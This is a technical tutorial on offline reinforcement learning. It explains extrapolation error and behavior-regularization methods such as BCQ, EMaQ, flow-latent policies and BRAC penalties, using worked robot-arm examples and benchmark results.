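# Behavior-regularized offline reinforcement learning: holding a learned policy close to demonstration data

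## Learning from a fixed dataset, and why value estimates go wrong

In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behavior, without trying anything out for itself. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, the learner acts, observes what follows and adjusts. That suits games and simulators better than settings where a mistake is expensive or dangerous. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. Letting a half-trained program treat patients would be unsafe, but records exist of what physicians did and what happened next. Older papers call the same problem batch reinforcement learning.

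To do better than the behavior recorded in the dataset, a program must act differently, but it has no way to check how that would turn out. Much of the field responds with behavior regularization, a penalty or restriction that keeps the learned behavior close to the recorded behavior.

### States, actions and values

In one task from robomimic, a benchmark from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), a simulated robot arm must pick up a can and put it in a bin. Twenty times a second, the program controlling the arm reads the *state* s, which includes the can's position and orientation, both in absolute terms and relative to the gripper. It then outputs an *action* a of seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation, and one that opens or closes its fingers. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance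 in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes a robomimic dataset of 200 successful attempts by a single experienced operator who steered the arm remotely.

The robot receives a *reward* r after each action. Robomimic's rewards are sparse, according to *RoboFFT* (2026), which allows 300 steps, or 15 seconds, for the can task. Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the can lands in the bin, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from some point on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, success 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 and success 200 steps from now about 0.13, so the return is higher when the robot succeeds sooner.

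A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Where a policy always takes one particular action, π(s) stands for that action. Two value functions measure how good things are under a policy:

- V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy acts from there on.
- Q(s,a), the *Q-function*, is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

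The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the gripper is above the can, and the policy is equally likely to close its fingers now (Q = 0.30) or to go a little lower first (Q = 0.40). Then V is 0.35, and going lower has an advantage of 0.05.

The dataset D is a collection of transitions (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state. The policy that produced them is the *behavior policy*, π_β. Here one person produced the data, but Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define π_β as the distribution of recorded actions given the state, which also works when several people or programs contributed.

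### Copying the operator

The simplest way to use such a dataset is to copy the recorded behavior. *Behavior cloning* (BC) does this with supervised learning. It fits a policy that gives the recorded actions the highest possible log-probability, and it ignores the rewards. If the operator tends to fumble the grasp, the cloned policy learns to fumble it too. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes the general point that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can perform badly.

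Another weakness appears only when the clone controls the arm. Suppose it lowers the gripper a centimeter to the left of where the operator would have. No demonstration passes through that state, so the clone's next action is partly a guess, and a bad guess moves the arm even farther from the demonstrated states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes error on the states the expert visited, which is all that cloning minimizes, from error along the learner's own path.

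Levine and colleagues quantify the gap, following a 2011 analysis by Ross and colleagues. If the clone errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes over a task of H steps is C + H²ε, where C is a constant. The H² term arises because the clone may reach unfamiliar states at any of the H steps, and can then make mistakes on all the steps that remain. If the expert could also label the states that the clone reaches, the guarantee would improve to C + Hε. With H = 300 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring C, the guarantee is 90 mistakes without the extra labels and 0.3 with them. Both are worst cases, and a real arm may do far better.

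*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. It also shows that when the expert always acts the same way in the same state, cloning's shortfall is at most of order |S|H²/N, for |S| possible states and N demonstrations, so more demonstrations help. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, like the arm's seven numbers, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the physical system is stable. It also offers preliminary evidence that more complex policy classes may avoid this growth, and that expert data avoid it if they include the states a policy is likely to reach.

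The standard remedy, DAgger, is to run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached, add the answers to the data, and train again (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026). An offline learner cannot do this because it cannot run the policy during training.

### Learning from the rewards

Reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, which cloning throws away. It trains a *critic*, a neural network that estimates Q(s,a). The return after an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so for each recorded transition the critic's output should match the *Bellman target*

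r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s,a) and this target. The target includes the critic's estimate at the next state, so the critic learns partly from its own estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*. In the can task, every transition except the last in each demonstration has r = 0, so its target is just the critic's discounted estimate at the next state. The single reward at the end propagates backward one step at a time.

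This looks precarious, but it has an advantage over cloning. Suppose one demonstration approaches the can well and grasps it badly, while another approaches badly and grasps well. If the two pass through similar states, bootstrapping can credit the good approach with the value of the good grasp. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the field's standard benchmark, calls this *stitching*. The learner combines a path from A to B with a path from B to C to form a path from A to C that no one recorded.

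With continuous actions, the program cannot list every action and pick the one with the highest value, so a second network, the *actor*, represents the policy. *Actor-critic* training alternates between updating the critic and updating the actor. For each batch of transitions, the program computes targets, usually with a slowly updated copy of the critic for stability, and moves the critic's estimates toward them. It then adjusts the actor so that its actions get higher values from the critic.

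### Extrapolation error

The reward r and the next state s′ in the target come from the dataset, but the actor chooses the action π(s′), and the operator may never have done anything like it. As Levine and colleagues point out, the critic is trained only on recorded states, so only the actions can be unfamiliar during training. Once the policy drives the arm, it also encounters unfamiliar states, for the same reasons as in cloning. An action that is absent or rare in the data for a given state is *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

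Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting error *extrapolation error*. It is the error in value estimates caused by a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions that the current policy would visit. They list three sources of this error.

*Absent data.* The dataset may not contain the pair (s′, π(s′)) or anything similar. The critic still outputs a value for it, which may be arbitrarily wrong. For example, the operator never moved the gripper sideways at full speed over the can, so the 200 demonstrations do not determine the value of doing so.

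*Model bias.* The same action in the same state can lead to different results. The target should average over these results according to their true probabilities, but training averages over them as they occur in the dataset. Suppose a certain grip drops the can one time in five. The 200 demonstrations are all successes, so the drops that ruined an attempt are missing, and the grip looks safer than it is.

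*Training mismatch* can make value estimates wrong even where data exist, because training weights each error by how often the transition occurs in the dataset. If the learned policy often enters situations that the operator rarely entered, the critic is least accurate where the policy most relies on it. Reweighting the data toward the current policy helps only if the dataset contains the relevant transitions.

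Random errors in the critic's estimates cause harm even when they average to zero, because the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimated values. If three actions each have a true value of 0.30 and the critic estimates them at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the estimates are right on average, but the actor moves to the third action and the target uses 0.40. Bootstrapping then carries the excess to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.10 is still 0.099 one step earlier and about 0.037 a hundred steps earlier, not counting new errors.

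An online learner can correct an overestimate by acting on it. If it overrates flinging the gripper sideways, it tries that, the can stays where it was, and the failed attempt enters the data and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful online, since they lead the learner to try what it knows least about. An offline learner never makes the attempt, so the estimate stays too high, the actor keeps moving toward the overrated action, and the next round of targets includes the error. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic algorithm on fixed data, its value estimates became unstable or diverged.

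Collecting more of the same data does not reliably help. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Kumar and colleagues on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in which an actor-critic learner's return first rose and then fell sharply during training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. The diagnosis was instead that the learner overestimates the value of out-of-distribution actions, which Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) still treat as the field's central challenge in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

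### A price on leaving the data

Behavior regularization attacks the problem at the actor. In the general form that Wu and colleagues set out, the actor maximizes

E[Q(s,a)] − α D(π, π_β),

averaged over the states in the dataset, with a drawn from the learned policy π. D is some measure of how far the policy's choices in a state differ from the behavior policy's. The number α is the *constraint strength*, the price of each unit of difference. At α = 0 the penalty vanishes and plain actor-critic training remains, with nothing to stop the actor from chasing the critic's errors. As α → ∞ the values cease to matter, and the best the actor can do is match the behavior policy, which is behavior cloning by another route.

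A common choice for D is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average over the learned policy's actions of log π(a|s) − log π_β(a|s). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Return to the gripper above the can, and let the operator close at once 90% of the time and go lower first 10% of the time. For a policy that does each half the time, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

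A policy that always goes lower first has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats. If the operator had never gone lower first, any policy that sometimes did so would have an infinite divergence. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging over the operator's actions instead of the learned policy's gives 0.37 nats for the even policy, and minimizing the divergence in that direction is the same as behavior cloning.

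With the critic's values of 0.30 for closing at once and 0.40 for going lower, the objective works out as follows.

| Policy (close at once / go lower) | Expected Q | KL divergence | Objective at α = 0.1 | at α = 0.05 | at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the operator (90% / 10%) | 0.31 | 0 | **0.310** | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| Even (50% / 50%) | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.299 | **0.324** | 0.345 |
| Always go lower (0% / 100%) | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.170 | 0.285 | **0.377** |

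Of these three policies, the highest α favors copying, the middle α favors a compromise, and the lowest favors the one the critic scores highest. The formula gives the same result whether or not the 0.40 is accurate. A high α wastes a real improvement if the 0.40 is accurate, and a low α makes the arm act on an error if the 0.40 comes from extrapolation. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang, et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off, in which constraints that are too tight prevent improvement on the dataset and constraints that are too loose allow out-of-distribution actions. Computing the divergence directly also requires an estimate of the behavior policy, typically a clone, because the policy itself is usually unknown.

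Mao and colleagues also sort methods into three kinds by what the policy must stay close to. A *density constraint* keeps the policy's probabilities near those of the behavior policy, for instance by limiting the KL divergence. A *support constraint* permits any action to which the behavior policy gives more than some small probability, no matter how often the learned policy chooses it. A *sample constraint* permits only actions that the dataset records for the state. A policy that always goes lower first would break a tight density constraint but could satisfy the other two.

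### The standard yardstick

Most comparisons between these methods use D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each of its tasks pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator. Researchers run the finished policy in the simulator because the dataset alone cannot reliably show how well the policy would do when it departs from the recorded actions. For HalfCheetah and two other simulated walking or running robots, the "random" dataset comes from an untrained policy and the "medium" dataset from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything the partly trained policy experienced during its training, and "medium-expert" is an equal mixture of medium and expert data. Other tasks send a four-legged robot through mazes, where success depends on stitching together parts of different recorded paths, or have a simulated hand learn from 25 human demonstrations.

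Scores are normalized so that random play gets 0 and an expert gets 100:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135.0, so a policy with an average return of 6,000 scores about 50.6. A score can fall below 0, and it can exceed 100 because the reference expert is not the best policy possible. Han and colleagues still reported their 2026 results on D4RL, along with a newer benchmark, NeoRL2.

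## BCQ: choosing only among actions that resemble the data

In 2018 Fujimoto and colleagues ran the experiment behind the term "extrapolation error" on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling. They trained DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a standard actor-critic algorithm, on transitions that another DDPG agent had collected. The learner controlled the robot only in test runs, which were not added to its training data.

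The researchers tested three kinds of data. For the *final buffer*, they trained an agent online for a million steps, adding heavy random noise to its actions so that it tried many different ones, and kept every transition. In the *concurrent* setting, two agents learned at the same time from one growing buffer for a million steps, but only one of them chose the actions. In the *imitation* setting, a fully trained agent supplied a million expert transitions.

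In all three settings the learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data. Its value estimates were unstable on the final buffer and diverged in the other two settings. The final buffer was large and varied, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure. Poor data do not explain it either, because the learner failed to learn at all from expert data. It quickly began choosing non-expert actions that its critic overrated.

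The concurrent result surprised the researchers most. Both agents ran the same algorithm on the same transitions and differed only in their starting weights and in which one controlled the robot. The passive agent, which unlike the active agent could not test the actions it overrated, did worse in every trial.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), picks the action with the highest critic value, but only from candidates that resemble the recorded actions.

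### What holds for a table

The theory behind BCQ concerns problems small enough to store Q as a table with one cell for each state-action pair. A Markov decision process (MDP) formally describes such a problem by specifying its states and actions, the probability of each next state, the rewards and the discount. The algorithm is Q-learning, whose Bellman target uses the highest-valued action at the next state.

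Fujimoto and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that Q-learning on a fixed batch B finds the optimal values of M_B, an MDP implied by the batch, rather than those of the true MDP, M. In M_B, the probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s is the share of recorded (s,a) transitions that ended in s′. If the batch has no record of an action in a state, taking it there ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the initial Q-value for that state and action.

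A two-state problem from their supplement shows the consequence. Action a₁ in state s₀ earns 1, and every other choice earns 0. The batch holds two transitions: a₁ in s₀ leads to s₁, and a₀ in s₁ leads back to s₀. This is the optimal behavior, and with γ = 0.9 it is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 from s₀ and 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74 from s₁. Now suppose that every cell of the table starts at 20. The cells for unrecorded actions never change, and Q-learning settles on these values:

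| State | Recorded action | Unrecorded action |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a₁: 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 | a₀: 20 |
| s₁ | a₀: 0.9 × 20 = 18 | a₁: 20 |

The learner picks the unrecorded action in both states and never earns any reward. If the table's arbitrary starting value had been 0, Q-learning would have found the optimal policy, because the unrecorded actions would have kept an estimated value of 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues define the error of a pair as the policy's true value minus its value in M_B, so it is −20 for the unrecorded actions here. For a policy π the error obeys a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

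ε(s,a) = Σ [p_M(s′|s,a) − p_B(s′|s,a)] · [r + γQ_B(s′, π(s′))] + γ Σ p_M(s′|s,a) · ε(s′, π(s′)),

where both sums run over the possible next states s′. The first sum is the mismatch between real and recorded transition probabilities, weighted by value. The second carries back the error from the states that follow. Lemma 1 draws the conclusion that the error along a policy's path is zero for every possible reward function exactly when M and M_B have the same transition probabilities at every pair the policy visits. They may disagree anywhere else.

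If the dynamics are deterministic, one recorded transition determines a state-action pair's transition probabilities exactly. A policy is *batch-constrained* if every state-action pair it visits is in the batch. By Theorem 2, a learner can evaluate a policy without error in a deterministic MDP if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. Such a policy exists if the batch contains the start state and is *coherent*, meaning that every recorded next state, unless it ends the episode, also appears as a state with a recorded action. Any dataset of complete trajectories is coherent.

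The tabular algorithm is Q-learning with the maximum in the target taken only over actions that the batch records for s′. By Theorem 4, it converges to the best batch-constrained policy, given deterministic dynamics, a coherent batch and the usual conditions on learning rates and sampling. That policy does at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the batch. In the two-state problem, the algorithm's values converge to 5.26 and 4.74 from any initial table. The algorithm can also join recorded paths at states they share.

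Most robots don't meet these assumptions. If a grip drops the can one time in five, any finite set of recordings may fail to match that probability exactly, and Lemma 1 then gives no guarantee. Using neural networks adds two more difficulties.

Continuous states practically never recur, so each recorded state has only one recorded action. A strict constraint, allowing only the actions recorded in each state, would leave the learner nothing to choose between. The constraint has to be loosened to allow actions similar to those in the batch, and the proofs do not cover this looser version.

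The other is that a network's outputs are not independent of one another, as the cells of a table are. The supplement illustrates this with kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that estimates an action's value in one state from recorded uses of the same action in similar states. The two-state batch contains one example of each action, so the method gives a₁ a value of 5.26 and a₀ a value of 4.74 in both states. It therefore always picks a₁, which earns nothing in s₁. Its values are exactly right for the two recorded pairs but wrong for the pairs missing from the batch.

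### The algorithm

BCQ uses a generative model of the recorded actions instead of requiring that an action appear in the batch. The model is a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a recorded state and action and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian over a short vector z, the *latent*. The decoder takes the state and a z drawn from that Gaussian and reconstructs the action. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a small penalty on the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and a standard one. After training, the decoder can generate actions without the encoder, because a z drawn from the standard Gaussian should decode to an action the behavior policy might have taken.

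Fujimoto and colleagues give z twice as many numbers as the action, which would be 14 for the robot arm in the can task. When sampling z, they clip each number to between −0.5 and 0.5 to keep the decoder's output close to actions in its training data.

To build the target for a transition (s, a, r, s′), BCQ does the following:

1. It draws n = 10 candidate actions for s′ from the decoder.
2. A *perturbation network* adds a correction to each candidate, with every component between −Φ and Φ.
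3. Slowly updated copies of two critics score each corrected candidate. BCQ combines the two scores as λ × (lower score) + (1 − λ) × (higher score), with λ = 0.75.
4. The target is r plus γ times the best combined score, and both critics move toward it.

The perturbation network then learns corrections that raise the first critic's estimate. Without this network, finding a good action might take a prohibitive number of samples. To choose an action, the trained policy draws ten candidates, corrects them, and takes the one the first critic scores highest.

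The weighted minimum adds some pessimism. If the critics value one action at 0.30 and 0.50, its combined score is 0.35. An action valued at 0.36 and 0.40 scores 0.37 and is chosen instead, although its plain average is lower. The critics tend to disagree most where data are scarce, so the rule favors actions that lead to familiar states.

The researchers tried relying only on disagreement among critics. On the expert Hopper data, they trained a policy to choose the actions on which an ensemble of four or ten critics agreed most. The value estimates were stable, but the policy did not stay with the expert's actions.

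### From cloning to Q-learning

The settings n and Φ determine how much the critic influences the choice of action. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy executes a single action drawn from the decoder, which is behavior cloning. As n grows without limit and Φ widens to cover all possible actions, the policy picks the action with the highest critic value, as in Q-learning. BRAC and TD3+BC also cover the range between behavior cloning and Q-learning, but they use a penalty instead of a candidate set.

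Φ limits how far an action may move from the sampled one, but it doesn't account for whether the behavior policy would ever have taken the resulting action. A small change could take the gripper from a common grasp to one that no operator used. When Φ = 0, the policy can make any action at most n times as likely as the sampler does.

To see this, rank all the actions that the sampler could produce in a state by their critic score, and let u be the fraction that score no higher than a given action. If no two actions have the same score, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its density at rank u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, against 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the actions actually chosen:

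KL = E[ln n + (n − 1) ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is −1/n. Two samples give 0.19 nats, five give 0.81, ten give 1.40 and a hundred give 3.62.

The result does not depend on the critic, so choosing the best of ten actions puts the policy 1.40 nats from the sampler whether the critic's scores are excellent or pure noise. The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so when n is 10, an action that the sampler produces once in a thousand draws can be chosen at most about once in a hundred decisions. This helps protect against a wildly overrated action, but it still allows about three such choices over the 300 steps of the can task.

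When candidates can repeat, the divergence is smaller. Language model developers also use best-of-n selection, with a learned reward model in place of the critic, and for years researchers quoted ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence there too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact when outputs rarely repeat. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for any n.

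The example of the gripper above the can shows the difference. The operator goes lower first only 10% of the time. If the critic prefers going lower, best-of-10 does so whenever at least one of the ten draws is that action, which has probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The divergence is then 0.89 nats instead of 1.40. For any n, it cannot exceed 2.30 nats, the divergence of a policy that always goes lower.

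### BCQ on four kinds of data

Fujimoto and colleagues compared BCQ with DDPG, a version of Q-learning that splits each action component into ten bins, and two forms of cloning, one of which used BCQ's VAE. They ran five random seeds on each of three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They also added a fourth setting to the three earlier ones, *imperfect demonstrations*, with 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions.

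BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy in all four settings, with stable value estimates and a single set of hyperparameters. It also beat every other method, except that plain cloning won on expert data. The BCQ paper calls that result unsurprising, and the calculation above helps explain it. When every recorded action is an expert's, choosing the highest-valued of 10 samples can improve the policy little, but it still moves the policy away from the data in the direction of the critic's errors.

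The imperfect demonstrations suited BCQ best. Cloning reproduced the noise along with the skill, while BCQ did much better than the noisy demonstrator because its critic assigned higher values to the good actions than to the random ones. Choosing among recorded actions helps when the dataset contains both good and bad actions for similar situations, as it did here.

An experiment on Φ supports this. On expert data, raising Φ lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable. The researchers concluded that Φ should be small enough to keep actions near the generated ones but large enough to allow learning where the data include exploration. No single value can therefore suit both expert and exploratory data.

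With slight changes to the hyperparameters, BCQ's value function sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah in the concurrent setting, after 750,000 or more training iterations. The authors suspected that the VAE had begun to generate out-of-distribution actions. BCQ still performed well in those runs, which they attributed to the part of the algorithm that resembles behavior cloning.

All the demonstrators in these tests were trained programs. The robomimic study later ran BCQ on demonstrations by people.

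### Removing the perturbation

If the sampler is good and n is large enough, the perturbation network should be unnecessary. Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) tested this in *EMaQ* by setting Φ to zero, which leaves only a model of the behavior policy and a set of critics. Their target is r plus γ times the best critic score among n sampled actions.

In the tabular case, sampling N = 1 action provably gives the value of the behavior policy, and as N grows, the result approaches the value of the best policy limited to actions the behavior policy could take. A larger N never gives a worse policy. The proof assumes exact values and an exact behavior policy, but in practice, performance on D4RL's medium-expert data tended to fall as N rose from 5 to 400. Sampling more actions raises the chance of drawing an out-of-distribution action with an overestimated value, so a small N acts as regularization.

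On HalfCheetah's random dataset, sampling just five actions at each step and taking the one with the highest critic value raised the return from about 0 to about 2,000, a D4RL normalized score of roughly 18. The researchers treat N, the number of sampled actions a dataset needs, as a measure of how hard the problem is.

They report these normalized scores, among others, with the best hyperparameter setting for each method:

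| D4RL dataset | Cloning | BCQ | EMaQ | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete | 27.2 | 26.5 | 36.9 | 64 |
| Kitchen, partial | 46.2 | 69.3 | 74.6 | 8 |
| Ant in small maze | 59.0 | 25.5 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Ant in small maze, diverse | 58.8 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 50 |
| Ant in medium maze, play | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 | – |
| Simulated hand with pen, cloned | 24.5 | 43.8 | 27.9 | 128 |

BCQ's small-maze result has a standard deviation of 20, so its exact rank matters little. The medium maze is more informative. No method made progress there, and choosing among candidate actions cannot help if the critic has not learned which way leads to the goal. The results for all methods are also optimistic, because each method's best setting was picked by its score, which someone with only a dataset could not do.

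The choice of generator mattered more than Ghasemipour and colleagues expected from cloning scores. EMaQ used an *autoregressive* model, which generates an action one component at a time, each conditional on those before it. When the researchers replaced it with a VAE, performance dropped sharply, in most cases below earlier published results, and no longer rose steadily with N. Yet the two generators scored almost the same when each acted on its own samples without selection by the critic. A model's average behavior reveals little about its rarest samples, which best-of-N selects when the critic overrates them.

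### Atari and a probability threshold

A joystick game has few enough actions that a program can compute the probability of each one, so no sampling or perturbation is necessary. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained a cloning network on the recorded actions. They then chose the action the critic rated highest among those whose probability, divided by that of the most likely action, exceeded a threshold τ, which they set to 0.3. A threshold of 0 gives Q-learning, and a threshold near 1 imitates the most common action.

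Suppose the clone gives four joystick moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Relative to the largest, these are 1, 0.42, 0.17 and 0.08, so only the first two pass the threshold, and BCQ takes whichever of them the critic rates higher every time. The threshold can be stricter than sampling. For the gripper above the can, it would exclude going lower first, since 0.10/0.90 is only 0.11, whereas best-of-10 would choose that action about 65% of the time if the critic rated it highest.

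The data came from a partly trained agent playing nine Atari games. The agent learned online for 10 million steps with DQN (Deep Q-Network, a standard Q-learning algorithm for games), then played the 10 million steps that made up the dataset, with some random actions mixed in. Discrete BCQ beat every other method on every game. Standard Q-learning methods did poorly, and KL-control, which adds a KL penalty toward the behavior policy, often started well and then collapsed as its value estimates diverged.

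On most games, however, BCQ only matched the performance of the partly trained agent with its random actions removed. The authors judged this closer to robust imitation than to true batch reinforcement learning. BCQ had learned to leave out the random actions, but its data came from a single policy that explored little, so they contained few better actions. An earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion about ordinary Q-learning on Atari, but its data were an agent's full 50-million-step training history, which contains many different policies.

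### Flow models and actors in latent space

By 2025 researchers had largely moved from VAEs to more expressive models of the behavior policy. A *flow model* turns a vector of Gaussian noise into an action by moving it in small steps along a learned velocity field. The network learns this field by predicting the direction x₁ − x₀ from (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, a mixture of a noise vector x₀ and a recorded action x₁ in random proportions. *Diffusion models* also start from noise and remove it step by step. Both can represent the actions of an operator who sometimes approaches the can from the left and sometimes from the right, whereas a single Gaussian would put most of its probability in between.

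The simplest way to use a generative model of the actions in the data is to sample several actions and execute the one with the highest critic value, as BCQ does but without its perturbation. IDQL does this with a diffusion model and IFQL with a flow model. Another approach keeps the generative model fixed and trains an actor to choose its input noise. This idea goes back to methods from 2020 to 2022 that trained actors in the latent space of a VAE.

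Xia and Sun (2026), in *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach an exact KL penalty. They train a flow on the dataset and freeze it. Then they run it backward to find the noise vector that corresponds to each recorded action, and train both the critic and a Gaussian actor on noise vectors. Because the flow matches each noise vector to one action and each action to one noise vector, the KL divergence between two policies is the same in both spaces. In noise space the behavior policy is just a standard Gaussian, so the divergence has a simple formula:

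KL = ½ Σ (σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²),

summed over the components of the actor's mean μ and standard deviation σ. Moving the mean of one component by 1.68 standard deviations costs 1.4 nats, the same as picking the best of ten. Unlike best-of-n, the actor can spend this divergence unevenly, moving far in states where the critic sees a large gain and hardly at all elsewhere.

Xia and Sun tested Flow Latent Policy (FLP) on OGBench, a newer benchmark of simulated robot tasks, with eight random seeds. The table gives success rates in percent. FQL (Flow Q-Learning) is a recent method that keeps a fast one-step policy near a flow model by penalizing the squared distance between their actions.

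| Task | Cloning | IFQL | FQL | FLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 11 | 28 | 79 | 75 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 2 | 60 | 58 | 72 |
| Ant soccer | 1 | 33 | 60 | 69 |
| Arm with two cubes | 2 | 14 | 29 | 69 |
| Arm, 4×4 puzzle | 0 | 25 | 17 | 20 |

FLP's advantage is largest with the two cubes and absent in the puzzle, where IDQL did best at 29%. The scores for the other methods come from the FQL paper, so the conditions were not identical. IFQL also differs from FLP in more than how it picks actions.

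FLP also uses best-of-N, drawing four noise vectors from the actor and keeping the one with the highest score. Eight or sixteen did not do reliably better, and Xia and Sun suggest that larger values push the policy off the data, as in EMaQ. A KL weight of α = 1 worked on nearly all tasks, while 0.1 and 0.3 let the policy drift and made it less stable. They attribute this narrow range to the KL divergence, which ignores how far apart two actions are. A distance penalty, by contrast, strongly discourages switching from a left-hand approach to a right-hand one, even if the data contain plenty of both. Xia and Sun acknowledge that the divergence is exact only with respect to the flow model, so if the flow fits the data badly, the divergence is measured from the wrong policy.

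Other recent methods drop the penalty and limit the noise directly. An unrestricted actor tends to push its noise vector ever farther from zero to raise the critic's score, until the generator receives inputs outside its training range and produces out-of-distribution actions. BCQ guarded against the same problem by clipping z to ±0.5. *ReFORM* (2026) trains its flow on noise confined to a ball, so the actor cannot choose a noise vector outside the trained range. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (Im, Kolobov and colleagues, 2026) places all noise vectors on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of components, because nearly all draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie close to that distance from zero.

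These methods differ in how they train the actor that chooses the noise. The critic learns from recorded actions, so it scores actions, not noise. *RLMM-Flow* (2026), which applies latent steering to robots that move around while handling objects, trains a second critic on noise vectors to reproduce the first one's scores. Im and colleagues object that the second critic can match those scores and still have the wrong gradient, which the actor follows. They use a generator that produces an action in one step, so they can pass the original critic's gradient back through it to the actor. They report that their method beats cloning and other latent-steering methods on OGBench and on real robots, without tuning a constraint strength.

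Having no constraint strength to tune is convenient on a real robot, where each trial of a new setting takes time and may break something. But the sphere doesn't favor common actions over rare ones, so if the critic overrates an action the operator took once in a thousand times, the actor can choose it every time. Best-of-10 sampling would choose it at most about once in a hundred times.

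## BRAC and TD3+BC: a penalty for leaving the data

BCQ restricts the actions a policy can choose from, whereas a penalty leaves every action available but lowers the score of a policy that departs from the data, as in the objective E[Q(s,a)] − α D(π, π_β) from the first section. By 2019 several methods used such a penalty, but they differed in so many details that it was hard to tell which details mattered. Wu and colleagues therefore built behavior regularized actor critic (BRAC), a common framework for changing one part of a method at a time and measuring the effect.

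### Penalizing the actor or the critic

The simpler option is a *policy penalty*, which appears only in the actor's objective. The critic keeps its usual target, r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the learned policy. With a *value penalty*, the same term also enters the critic's target:

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α D(π(·|s′), π_β(·|s′))].

The critic then estimates the future return minus all the penalties the policy will incur along the way.

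In the example of the gripper above the can, a policy that always goes lower first has an expected value of 0.40 and a KL divergence from the operator of 2.30 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.115 at α = 0.05. Under a policy penalty, the action that brought the gripper to this state has a value of 0.99 × 0.40 ≈ 0.396. Under a value penalty, its value is 0.99 × (0.40 − 0.115) ≈ 0.282, which is less than the 0.307 it would have if the policy copied the operator. The value penalty therefore steers the policy away from states where it would later leave the data.

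These penalties add up over a long task. At α = 0.05, a policy that stays 0.5 nats from the operator for 100 steps accumulates a discounted penalty of about 1.58, more than the reward of 1 for landing the can. The same α therefore constrains the policy much more tightly as a value penalty than as a policy penalty.

### BEAR and the idea of matching support

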